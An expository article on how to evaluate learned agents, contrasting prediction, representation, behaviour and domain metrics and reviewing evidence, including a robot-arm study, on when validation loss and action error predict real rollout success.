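# Combining model-level, behaviour and domain metrics to evaluate learned agents

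## Learned agents, competence and the three kinds of metric

A learned agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a road network or a robot's workbench, using a rule learned from examples or from trial and error. Researchers score these agents with three kinds of metric. Model-level metrics measure the model without letting it act, for instance by checking how well it predicts a human driver's recorded steering. Behaviour metrics measure what the agent does when it acts. Domain metrics measure the results that matter in its field of use, such as traffic infractions per kilometre. The three kinds often rank the same two agents differently, so an evaluator has to decide what each score is evidence of.

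### How an agent acts and learns

A common first test is CartPole, a small simulation in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, here the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then picks an *action*, a push to one side. The environment moves to a new *state* and returns a *reward*, a number that in CartPole is one for every step the pole stays up. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an *episode* as a fixed or variable number of these steps, after which the environment typically resets. The total reward the agent collects over an episode is its *return*. CartPole's four numbers describe the whole state, but in most realistic tasks an observation carries only partial information about it. A car's camera image, for example,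 doesn't show what is behind a parked lorry. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for training simulated characters and robots, assumes that observations are partial in this way.

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it usually gives a probability to each possible action. A *rollout* is one run in which the policy acts and its actions affect what it observes next. For example, a push too far to the left changes the angle the policy observes a moment later.

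In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. This requires a reward that reflects the desired behaviour, but some behaviour, such as courteous driving, is easier to demonstrate than to express as a number. Imitation learning starts from demonstrations instead. Because the aim is to replicate someone else's behaviour, the reward is often unavailable or unused (*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) calls the human or program that supplies the demonstrations the *teacher* rather than the more usual "expert", because a teacher can be proficient without being optimal. If the teacher is a driver who takes risks, an agent that copies the driver well will take the same risks.

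The simplest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. The training data are pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* that the teacher took in it. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) formulates training as finding the network weights that maximise the average of log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the teacher's action. An image classifier is trained with the same calculation. The objective does not include a reward or what happens after the action.

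### Competence and performance

Evaluators usually run trials to learn about an agent's underlying abilities. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare this to an animal laboratory, where researchers time rats in a maze to probe their ability to learn and explore.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of it on actual occasions. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the rules a speaker knows from speech that often breaks them. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that anyone who compares people with machines needs the same distinction. His examples include babies, who drop their toys as if they knew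 nothing about gravity, yet stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Poor motor control may have hidden what they knew. He also discusses the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, whom researchers taught sign language to get round the limits of a chimpanzee's vocal tract. Nim still never acquired its syntax, so in this case a missing capacity is the likelier explanation.

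*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence and avoids the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper stresses that a system can succeed without competence or fail despite having it, just as a student can pass by cheating or fail because of nerves. A lookup table of memorised sums is like the cheating student, because it returns right answers for the sums it holds but cannot handle a new one.

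Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the opposite error with an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar in language models. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each sentence. The question required the model to judge grammar explicitly as well as to know it. They also describe networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) that already contained a general circuit for the task while memorised answers still lowered their test scores. In both cases, measurements on the model revealed a capacity that was not fully visible in its answers.

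"Ideal conditions" is a poor fit for an agent that has to work outdoors. Coping with rain is part of driving, so rain does not mask a car's competence. From here on, *competence* means the capacity to do a task across the range of conditions the task covers. Somebody has to state that range before a test can mean much, and the stated range partly determines whether a failure counts against the agent or the test.

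The philosophers Harding and Sharadin take a different approach in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* and reach a similar conclusion. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". To test this, an evaluator needs *queries*, which are occasions for the capability to show itself, and a success condition for each query. In their example, a man named Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers show him only Yuan vases, the result is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

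Imitation learning researchers often test agents in situations the agents have already seen. Every CartPole episode starts with each of the four state variables at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and nothing else changes between training and testing, so an agent can get a perfect score with almost no generalisation. A test episode may even use the same random seed as one of the teacher's recordings, in which case the agent can match the teacher's reward by repeating memorised responses. Gavenski and colleagues counted 66 environments in the papers they reviewed. Six of these accounted for more than 80% of all uses, and five of those six demand little generalisation.

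It can also be unclear whether a score measures a policy or the procedure that trained it. Patterson and colleagues ran a single learning algorithm 30 times on one simple maze and found a large performance gap between the best and worst agents. Agents trained by the same algorithm can differ in their random starting weights and in the data they encounter. A success rate from one trained policy may therefore be a good measure of that policy but weak evidence about the training method.

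### The 2024 taxonomy

Researchers in imitation learning have mostly classified their metrics as quantitative or qualitative. Gavenski and colleagues object that this ignores what a metric means in context. For example, a small distance between an agent's path and its teacher's is a good result for a robot arm that must repeat a precise movement. But where only the destination matters, the same metric ranks an agent that follows the teacher and stops just short of the goal above one that reaches the goal by another route.

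They keep the old division but place it under a new one with three classes. Behaviour metrics measure what the agent does, usually through the environment's reward or the distance from some property of the teacher. Domain metrics measure properties that make sense only in one field. Model metrics measure the learned model itself, for example how accurately it predicts an action. They recommend that evaluators combine all three.

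Gavenski and colleagues found 50 different metrics in the literature. Papers used 41 quantitative metrics 109 times, which is about 92% of all uses. They used nine qualitative metrics ten times, so at most one of the nine was used more than once. The qualitative metrics include questionnaires about how human an agent seems and Turing tests, in which people watch a video and guess whether a human or a program is playing. The researchers regret that qualitative metrics are rare, which they attribute to cost, because the quantitative metrics don't show how human-like an agent is. The counts come from a search that started from two earlier surveys of imitation learning, so they describe that field and should not be taken to describe work on language-model agents.

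The survey uses "model metrics" for both prediction accuracy and views of the network's internals. Measuring accuracy requires only the model's outputs and recorded data to compare them with. Views of the internals include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input image with the strongest gradients, and t-SNE plots, which reduce high-dimensional activity to two dimensions so that clusters become visible. Accuracy and internal views need separate names because a network can predict well using internal features that nobody would want it to rely on.

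| Kind of metric | What the score comes from | Examples | Class in Gavenski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (model-level) | The model's outputs, compared with recorded data | Validation loss, accuracy, action error | Model |
| Representation (model-level) | The network's internal activity | Accuracy of a probe (a small classifier trained on that activity), saliency map, t-SNE plot | Model; saliency maps are "model-domain" |
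| Behaviour | Rollouts | Return, success rate, distance from the teacher's path | Behaviour |
| Domain | Results with meaning in one field only | Traffic infractions, time to collision, goals scored | Domain |

### Cases on the border

Domain metrics, like behaviour metrics, usually come from rollouts, so the difference between them lies in how a figure is interpreted. Return is a behaviour metric because every task with a reward function has one, even though the reward may be specific to one game. If the reward is one point per coin, the return equals the number of coins collected. That number serves as a behaviour metric when a researcher compares learning methods across many games, and as a domain metric when the researcher wants to know how well an agent plays this one.

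Success rate is harder to classify because the survey is inconsistent about it. Gavenski and colleagues list success rate, the share of episodes that reach a chosen goal, as a behaviour metric, but they list a robot's failure rate, the share that do not, as a domain metric, even though one is 100% minus the other. Both are behaviour metrics when the criterion is just reaching the goal. A count of one particular mishap, such as falls during a run, is a domain metric.

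Collisions are a domain metric for the same reason. A simulator can detect contact between any two bodies, but contact is a fault on a road and a normal part of football. A collision that ends the episode also lowers the return, so a single crash can affect two kinds of metric.

An evaluator can measure a policy's distance from its teacher with a prediction metric, which compares their actions on recorded states, or with a behaviour metric, which compares the paths they actually travel.

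Some experiments alter a network's activity while the agent acts, for example by suppressing a group of units and checking whether a game character still heads for the coin. Harding and Sharadin point out that a success condition can apply to a model's internal states as well as to its outputs, which suggests classifying a metric by what is scored. These experiments intervene on the internals but score the rollout, so they produce a behaviour metric. The result can still support a conclusion about representation, namely that the agent's behaviour depends on those units.

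### Open-loop scores, closed-loop scores and rank correlation

An *open-loop* test scores a policy on recorded situations. The evaluator compares the policy's proposed action with the recorded one, and the next situation comes from the recording whatever the policy proposed. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's action is carried out and affects the next situation. Prediction metrics on a policy's actions are open-loop, while return and success rate are closed-loop. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains in its account of behavioural cloning that low error on the teacher's states may not carry over to the states the policy reaches when it runs, because those states depend on the policy's own earlier actions.

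Gavenski and colleagues give a simple example in which a teacher's eleven recorded paths cross a small grid towards a goal square by several routes. In each square, the cloned policy takes the action that the teacher took there most often. In one square that action is "left", with four of ten recorded choices, and in the square to its left it is "right", with six of ten. An agent that enters either square moves back and forth between the two forever, and this happens from half of the non-goal squares, including the one where the recordings begin. Yet no other policy with one fixed action per square has higher open-loop accuracy, meaning agreement with the teacher's recorded actions.

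Researchers often use a *rank correlation* to measure how far two metrics agree across a set of agents. The most common is Spearman's rho, which uses only the order of the agents, not their scores. It is +1 when two metrics put the agents in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders are largely unrelated. Without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. For example, if five policies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by action error and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by success rate, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Although this value is high, randomly shuffling five policies produces one at least as high about one time in fifteen. A high rho also does not show that any of the agents is good, since two metrics can rank five bad policies in the same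 order.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges metrics for world models, which are learned predictors of how an environment will develop, into eight levels. The levels are ordered by how strong a claim the metrics can support, whereas the 2024 taxonomy organises metrics by what they measure. L0 covers whether a generated video looks plausible, and L1 whether it matches a recorded future. L6 covers whether policies rank in the same order inside the model as in reality or a trusted simulator, which can be measured with rank correlation, and L7 whether using the model leads to better decisions. The paper cautions that the levels mix several partly independent scales, such as open-loop versus closed-loop, so a model can do well at a high level and poorly at a low one. In its survey of roughly forty works close to decision-making,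 L1 and L7 were the most common levels, and only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies correctly.

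## Prediction metrics: what validation loss and action error show

Researchers can compute prediction metrics without a robot, simulator or road, so they often use them to decide which of many trained policies to run. This works only if policies with better scores also tend to perform better in rollouts. Experiments since 2020 have found relationships ranging from very strong to reversed, with better-scoring policies performing worse.

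### Accuracy, validation loss and action error

*Accuracy* is the fraction of predictions that are correct. It suits tasks with a few discrete actions, such as the left and right pushes in CartPole.

*Validation loss* is the training objective computed on held-out data, the recordings that researchers keep out of training. For a policy that gives a probability to each action, it is usually the cross-entropy:

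L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Validation loss is the behavioural cloning objective with its sign reversed, averaged over N held-out pairs. Suppose one policy gives the teacher's push a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.51. Both count as correct, so their accuracy is the same, but the pair adds 0.11 to the first policy's sum and 0.67 to the second's.

A robot arm's actions are continuous quantities such as joint positions, and an exact match with the teacher almost never occurs. Evaluators therefore measure how far off the prediction is. Many current robot policies also predict a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, defines mean action error for such policies as

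MAE = (1/NHJ) Σₙ Σₕ Σⱼ |âₙₕⱼ − aₙₕⱼ|

where N is the number of scored video frames, H the number of steps the robot would carry out before predicting again, J the number of joints, â the predicted value and a the recorded one. Predictions get worse further into the future. A policy scored over 100 steps will therefore tend to have a larger error than one scored over 24, even if the two are equally good at the next step.

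All these scores depend on where the held-out data came from. Gavenski and colleagues give the example of an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. Researchers use such models to fill in the missing actions when a teacher's recording, such as a video, shows only states. The model can be highly accurate on the data it learned from and poor on the teacher's recordings, because the two contain different kinds of situation. For instance, an agent that pushes a cart at random drops the pole within seconds, so its data contain few of the long balanced stretches that fill a good teacher's episodes. The survey recommends model metrics as a source of intuition about what an agent has learned, "but not as concrete proof".

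### Why a diffusion policy's loss is not an action error

For some policies, the validation loss measures something other than error in the actions. To train a *diffusion policy*, random noise is added to a chunk of the teacher's actions, and the network learns to predict that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over all noise levels from slight to overwhelming. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in a series of steps until a usable chunk of actions remains. The loss therefore scores single noise predictions, while the robot carries out the result of the whole series. *Flow matching*, a related method, trains the network to predict the direction from a noisy chunk back to the clean one, and its loss has the same limitation.

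Cowling measured held-out loss and action error on 700 checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). For Diffusion Policy and for SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to two to five times that value. But over the same period, action error stayed level with few demonstrations and fell with many, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy with 200 demonstrations.

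Cowling's explanation is that a network trained for a long time on a fixed set of demonstrations learns to pull any noisy input strongly towards actions it has already seen. The right action for a held-out frame is not among them, so many single repairs pull strongly towards a wrong action and the average loss rises. The full series of repairs still ends on a previously seen action that fits the situation, and the fit improves as training continues. Stopping when held-out loss began to rise would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

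### Compounding error

Action error is a better choice for such policies, but like accuracy and cross-entropy, it is an open-loop score. Once the policy acts for itself, a small mistake can lead to *compounding error*, in which the policy reaches a state that no demonstration covers, is more likely to make another mistake there, and so moves even further from the demonstrations.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how far an imitating policy's return can fall below its teacher's. Suppose the policy disagrees with the teacher on a fraction *e* of the states the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step is worth at most one point. The expected shortfall can then be on the order of T²e. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a single mistake can spoil. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior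 Cloning All You Need?*, note that this bound is tight, because a task with only three states can produce a shortfall of that order.

An agent that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps has a held-out accuracy of 99.9%, but the points it loses depend on what happens after a mistake. If it earns a point per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, it loses about 5 points on average over 100 steps and about 368 over 1,000, or about 75 times as many for a task ten times as long. If a mistake loses only the point for that step, the average losses are 0.1 points and 1 point. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot use it to tell which one applies.

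For years many researchers took the squared term as a reason to distrust behavioural cloning and to prefer methods that query the teacher while the agent acts. Foster and colleagues showed that the penalty depends partly on the loss. They analysed behavioural cloning trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy above, and proved that for a deterministic teacher

J(teacher) − J(policy) ≤ 4R · D²

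where J is expected return, R is the most an episode can pay, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The two distributions here are over whole episodes, the teacher's and the policy's. With *n* demonstrations, training on the log loss shrinks this distance in proportion to 1/n. When each step pays up to one point, R equals T, so the bound on the shortfall grows with T rather than T². Doubling the length of the task then doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee, where the older analysis would have quadrupled it.

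The proof avoids compounding by using the probability that the policy and the teacher disagree *anywhere* in an episode. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same on the teacher's runs as on the policy's. The older argument gains a factor of T in moving from the teacher's states to the policy's, but here that step adds no factor.

The result holds only if the set of policies the network can represent includes the teacher's and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as almost all neural policies do. The squared term returns if the policy learns a separate rule for each step, and it can return if the teacher acts partly at random, as a human demonstrator does. Where its conditions are met, the result has held up well, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes the statistical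 understanding of behavioural cloning as fairly complete because of it.

The guarantee concerns how fast a policy improves with more demonstrations, and it doesn't make the per-step error easier to interpret. In the 1,000-step example, an error of 0.1% per step still means a 63% chance of at least one mistake. Evaluators can, however, add up log loss over an episode, as the proof does, instead of averaging it over steps. For a deterministic teacher, the total on one demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have made every recorded choice. Even an average loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 1 over 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a probability of 37%.

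### Rewards that swing while the loss stays flat

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper involving two of the same researchers, showed how unstable the link between validation loss and return can be in practice. The researchers trained networks to imitate a teacher that walks a simulated two-legged robot for 1,000 steps. They made the problem as easy as they could, with a deterministic teacher and simulator, 1,000 demonstrations, and a network of the same type as the teacher's. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the return from rollouts varied widely, even between networks one training update apart. When the researchers slightly changed the weights of a good checkpoint, the loss changed almost linearly while the return changed erratically.

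The proposed explanation is that the weights jitter slightly from one update to the next because each update uses a small random batch of data. The jitter barely affects a single-step prediction, but the walking robot's dynamics amplify it over a long rollout. Fresh demonstrations at every update did not remove the swings, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger batches and a rapidly shrinking step size helped but required a lot of computation. The remedy that required the least was an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights over training, which smooths out the jitter.

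The loss in these experiments was a distance between actions, while the later theorem uses log loss, so the two results do not conflict. The experiments mean that agents from neighbouring checkpoints may walk very differently despite having the same validation loss, so an evaluator cannot use the loss to choose between them.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), usually known as robomimic, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained policies on tasks such as lifting a cube and fitting a square nut onto a rod. In simulation, they ran 50 rollouts at regular intervals during training to find the best checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was between 10% and 100% worse than the best one, and so was the last checkpoint. On a physical arm they could not test every checkpoint, so they reported results for the last one and called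 for better ways to choose.

Researchers reached a similar conclusion about agents that follow spoken instructions in a simulated playroom. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) relied on people to watch recorded rollouts and judge whether the agent had done the right thing, because no program could do this for most of the instructions. A follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), lists the need for human and programmatic tests beyond training and validation losses among its main contributions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reported that losses and log probabilities often correlated poorly with the scores people gave after interacting with an agent live.

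### Four policy families on one robot arm

These studies show that validation loss can fail but give little evidence about when. Cowling's experiment, published in October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to find out on a physical robot. A low-cost SO-101 arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control, held out 25, and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest. Each smaller training set was a subset of the larger ones.

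The policies came from four families. ACT predicts a chunk of actions directly. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA work as described above, and π₀.₅ is a pretrained flow-matching model of which Cowling trained only the part that outputs movements. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling also trained it on a *trimmed* copy of the demonstrations, which left out the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved. The analysis compares the held-out scores of 82 checkpoints with 930 rollouts on the arm, from ten standard ball positions.

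Within each family, policies with lower action error tended to succeed more often. The rank correlation between error and success, which should be near −1 for a useful metric, ranged from −0.88 for ACT to −0.23 for Diffusion Policy on untrimmed data. But more demonstrations both lower error and raise success, so the two would be correlated even if error gave no further information about success. Cowling tested this by simulating success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations, and by comparing only checkpoints trained on the same number.

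| Policy | Checkpoints | ρ, action error and success | ρ expected from number of demonstrations alone | ρ among checkpoints with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π₀.₅ | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

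The observed correlations between error and success are almost exactly what differences in the number of demonstrations alone would produce. The number of demonstrations would have predicted a policy's success about as well as its measured error did. Among policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, the correlations are small, mixed in sign and well within the range expected by chance. However, this comparison is a weak test, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. Each success rate is therefore uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the comparison could have missed a modest real link.

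Across families the relationship was reversed, and higher action error went with higher success. Cowling ranked the five rows of the table by action error and by success at 200 demonstrations, and the two rankings correlated at +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts. The correlation rests on five points, and random shuffling would produce a value at least that high about one time in 24. It also has a mechanical cause, since Cowling scored ACT over 100 future steps and Diffusion Policy over 24.

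SmolVLA and π₀.₅ can be compared more fairly because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π₀.₅ in 73%. Different horizons therefore cannot fully explain the mismatch between action error and success.

### The arm that never starts

Most of the gap in success rate between SmolVLA and π₀.₅ comes from rollouts in which the arm stayed in its resting position for the full 30 seconds. This failure, the most common in the study, occurred in 96% of rollouts for untrimmed Diffusion Policy and 47% for SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π₀.₅. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time at 200 demonstrations and π₀.₅ 73%, which is consistent with their nearly equal errors.

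Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. A policy that never starts moving even gets the first frames of an untrimmed recording right, because the demonstrator's arm is still and the correct prediction is to stay put. Driving researchers call a similar effect the inertia problem. In their recordings a stationary car usually remains stationary, so a cloned policy can learn to stay stopped.

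Trimming the recordings tests this explanation directly. Four Diffusion Policy models trained on the full recordings succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts (5%), while their counterparts trained on trimmed recordings succeeded in 34 of 70 (49%). The trimmed models had slightly worse validation scores, but this small difference means little because Cowling also trimmed the held-out recordings, so the scores come from different frames. Still, the scores did not indicate the nearly tenfold improvement in success rate on the robot.

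For SmolVLA, action error correlated strongly with success among rollouts in which the arm started (ρ = −0.81), but had almost no relation to how often it started (ρ = −0.18). With four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations using different random seeds, the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts, while the models' errors differed by about 1%. Cowling recommends reporting the rate of starting separately from the rate of success after starting.

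Models with almost identical validation scores also behaved differently in a comparison of weight averaging, the remedy that Block and colleagues proposed. Two untrimmed Diffusion Policy models trained with averaging started in 12 of 20 rollouts, against 2 of 20 for two models trained without it. The comparison covered only two pairs of models, trained and tested on different days, so something other than averaging may have caused the difference.

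The experiment covers one task on one arm in one laboratory. The room was also dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, which made the failure to start more common. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light, and the same checkpoints started in 16 of 50 in a separate test under brighter light. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other robots. However, held-out demonstrations missed the failure because a successful teacher never shows it, and the same applies to any other failure that such a teacher never shows.

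### Scoring the moments that decide the task

When the average error over a whole demonstration hides what matters, an evaluator can average over only part of the demonstration. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a gripper moving a bottle. The gripper can carry the bottle high or low without affecting the result, so different demonstrations take different paths and the policy's error there is large. The grasp takes only a moment, but a small error there makes the gripper lose the bottle. Ordinary mean squared error (MSE) averages over every frame, so the harmless errors made while carrying the bottle dominate the score.

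The CI-MSE metric has three steps. First, an AI model that can interpret video marks the critical intervals, such as contact, grasping and fine alignment, in each held-out demonstration. The evaluator then smooths the predicted actions as the robot's controller would. Finally, it compares predicted and recorded actions only inside the critical intervals, allowing a timing shift of a step or so, so that a correct grasp made slightly early doesn't count as an error.

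Huang and colleagues tested CI-MSE in simulation on a benchmark of 49 tasks, using 27 checkpoints that differed in architecture, amount of data, training time and other respects. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary MSE. The policy with the lowest CI-MSE had the highest success rate, 42.5 percentage points above that of the policy with the lowest ordinary MSE. Most of the improvement in correlation came from restricting the score to critical intervals, which alone moved it to −0.78. A control that only corrected for the size of the movements improved it far less, so the small size of critical movements does not fully explain the benefit.

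One comparison in the study covered five policies of the same design, trained on 20% to 100% of the data. Ordinary MSE was higher for the more successful policies (ρ = +0.90), whereas Cowling found the opposite sign when varying the number of demonstrations within a family. Comparing policies within one family therefore doesn't guarantee that lower error will go with greater success, at least when the data span many tasks. With CI-MSE, the correlation for these five policies had the expected sign, at −0.70.

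On a physical arm, the results were mixed. For pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, CI-MSE ranked the policies perfectly, but ordinary MSE did not. For unplugging a cable in unfamiliar surroundings, both metrics had a correlation of +0.40, when a useful error metric should have a negative one, and both picked the same poor policy. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score badly for not matching the style of the validation demonstrations. Each correlation is also based on only four policies, which a random ordering would rank perfectly one time in 24.

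CI-MSE is still an open-loop score. Huang and colleagues note that it can penalise a valid approach that no demonstrator used, and that it suits short tasks better than ones requiring planning or memory. It is also unlikely to help detect an arm that never starts moving, because the opening seconds of a recording usually lie outside the critical intervals.

### Loss and results as models scale

The best evidence for prediction metrics comes from experiments that hold the model's design fixed and vary its size and training data over a wide range. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate programs that play eight Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game that has random levels and requires long memory. Their NetHack models ranged from 200,000 to 200 million parameters. They ran each model in its game, for 100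 episodes in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack, and compared its average return with its validation loss.

For the best model at each level of computing power, loss and return followed a smooth curve in every game. The curve was regular enough for Tuyls and colleagues to predict the results of larger NetHack models before training them. The loss matched the forecast almost exactly, and the returns were slightly higher than predicted. Loss can therefore help forecast the score of an agent that has not yet been trained, which makes it useful for far more than detecting gross failure. Their best agent scored 7,784 points in the standard test, compared with 4,504 for the strongest earlier agent that had learned only from recordings.

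*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in driving. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of human driving to predict how road users will move. Validation loss and the distance between predicted and recorded paths both fell steadily as computing power increased. The researchers then adapted the models to steer a car through 30-second simulated scenes, and the number of failed scenes fell along a similar curve. They concluded that open-loop results (predictions compared with recordings) can be a good proxy for closed-loop results (driving in simulation).

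In other driving studies, including *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), more accurate motion prediction did not always go with better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in which models each study compares. Models from different sources differ in architecture, size and training objective, and any of these can change closed-loop behaviour without a matching change in the open-loop score. In their own experiment, they varied only scale and adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, because a timid driver and a pushy one can have similar prediction errors but fail in different ways.

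The same explanation fits most of the evidence from robots. Error misranked Cowling's families, which differ in their training objectives, horizons and tendency to sit still. Within each family, where those features are largely fixed, lower error went with higher success. The main exception is the reversal that Huang and colleagues found within one family.

Scaling studies do share a weakness with Cowling's comparison within families. More computing power lowers the loss and raises the return, just as extra demonstrations did for the arm, so the trend across budgets can be strong even if the link between two models trained on the same budget is weak. There is a sign of this in the NetHack results. For a training set of 40 billion samples, the fitted curves put the best model size at 138 million parameters for minimising loss and 32 million for maximising return. Choosing the size by validation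 loss alone would therefore give a model more than four times too large for playing well.

How a study defines success also matters. Tuyls and colleagues chose games that award points frequently, and they warn that the smooth relation may not hold where rewards are rare. In NetHack, they found that the curve would level off well below the teacher's score of about 17,000, possibly because the agent could not observe everything the teacher used. In the Waymo study, a scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The progress criterion measures similarity to the recorded driver, as the loss does, so some of the agreement follows from the definition.

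### Stopping training and finding broken runs

Prediction metrics are more dependable for tracking one policy through training than for choosing between policies. In Cowling's study, ACT's action error came within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps, so most of the later training did not improve accuracy. Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving when training ended, which suggests a longer run would be worth trying. Evaluators have to use action error to track diffusion and flow-matching policies, because their validation loss rises almost from the start.

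Behaviour can keep changing after the error curve flattens. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm, but cites an earlier community experiment in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%. If a simulator is available, it is sensible to check a few rollouts from later checkpoints before ending a training run.

Even this limited use requires held-out data. A model trained on 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly, so training loss was lowest for the policies that performed worst on the arm. Comparing amounts of data by training loss would therefore have wrongly favored fewer demonstrations. Among ACT checkpoints, the correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

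Held-out scores also expose mistakes in training. When a researcher trains dozens of policies with the same recipe, their errors fall as demonstrations are added and vary by a few percent between seeds. A run that loaded the wrong list of episodes or used a faulty setting stands out from this pattern, so the researcher can find it in minutes, before anyone spends an afternoon testing the policy on a robot.

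## Representation metrics: what a network's internal activity shows

Some of Cowling's robot policies moved the arm while others with almost the same action error did not, and prediction metrics do little to explain why. Representation metrics are computed from a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation.

Representation metrics can support the claim that a network's activations contain some information, such as the agent's location, or the separate claim that the policy uses this information to choose its actions. For example, a driving network's activations may differ between morning and evening images, so an evaluator could work out the time of day from them even if the time of day never affects the steering. To show that a policy uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the action changes.

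### Low-dimensional plots

A layer with 500 units turns each observation into a point in a 500-dimensional space. To plot these points in two dimensions, t-SNE gives each pair a probability of being neighbours, which is lower for points farther apart. It then calculates similar probabilities for positions on the plot and moves those positions until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Gavenski and colleagues describe researchers using these plots to check whether a model separates observations that call for different actions.

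Clear clusters in a t-SNE plot suggest that the activations differ between groups of observations, but the plot shows little else. t-SNE mainly preserves neighbours, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them may mean nothing. According to the survey, such plots depend heavily on the settings, are hard to interpret, and can be inconsistent across similar datasets.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is more stable because it gives the same result each time for the same data. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most. However, a direction with little variation can still determine the action, so PCA does not measure importance to the policy either.

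### Saliency maps

The simplest kind of saliency map shows |∂z/∂xᵢ| for every pixel xᵢ of the input image, where z is the network's score for the chosen action. A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. The map covers only tiny changes to one image, so it does not establish that the agent would act differently if a whole object disappeared.

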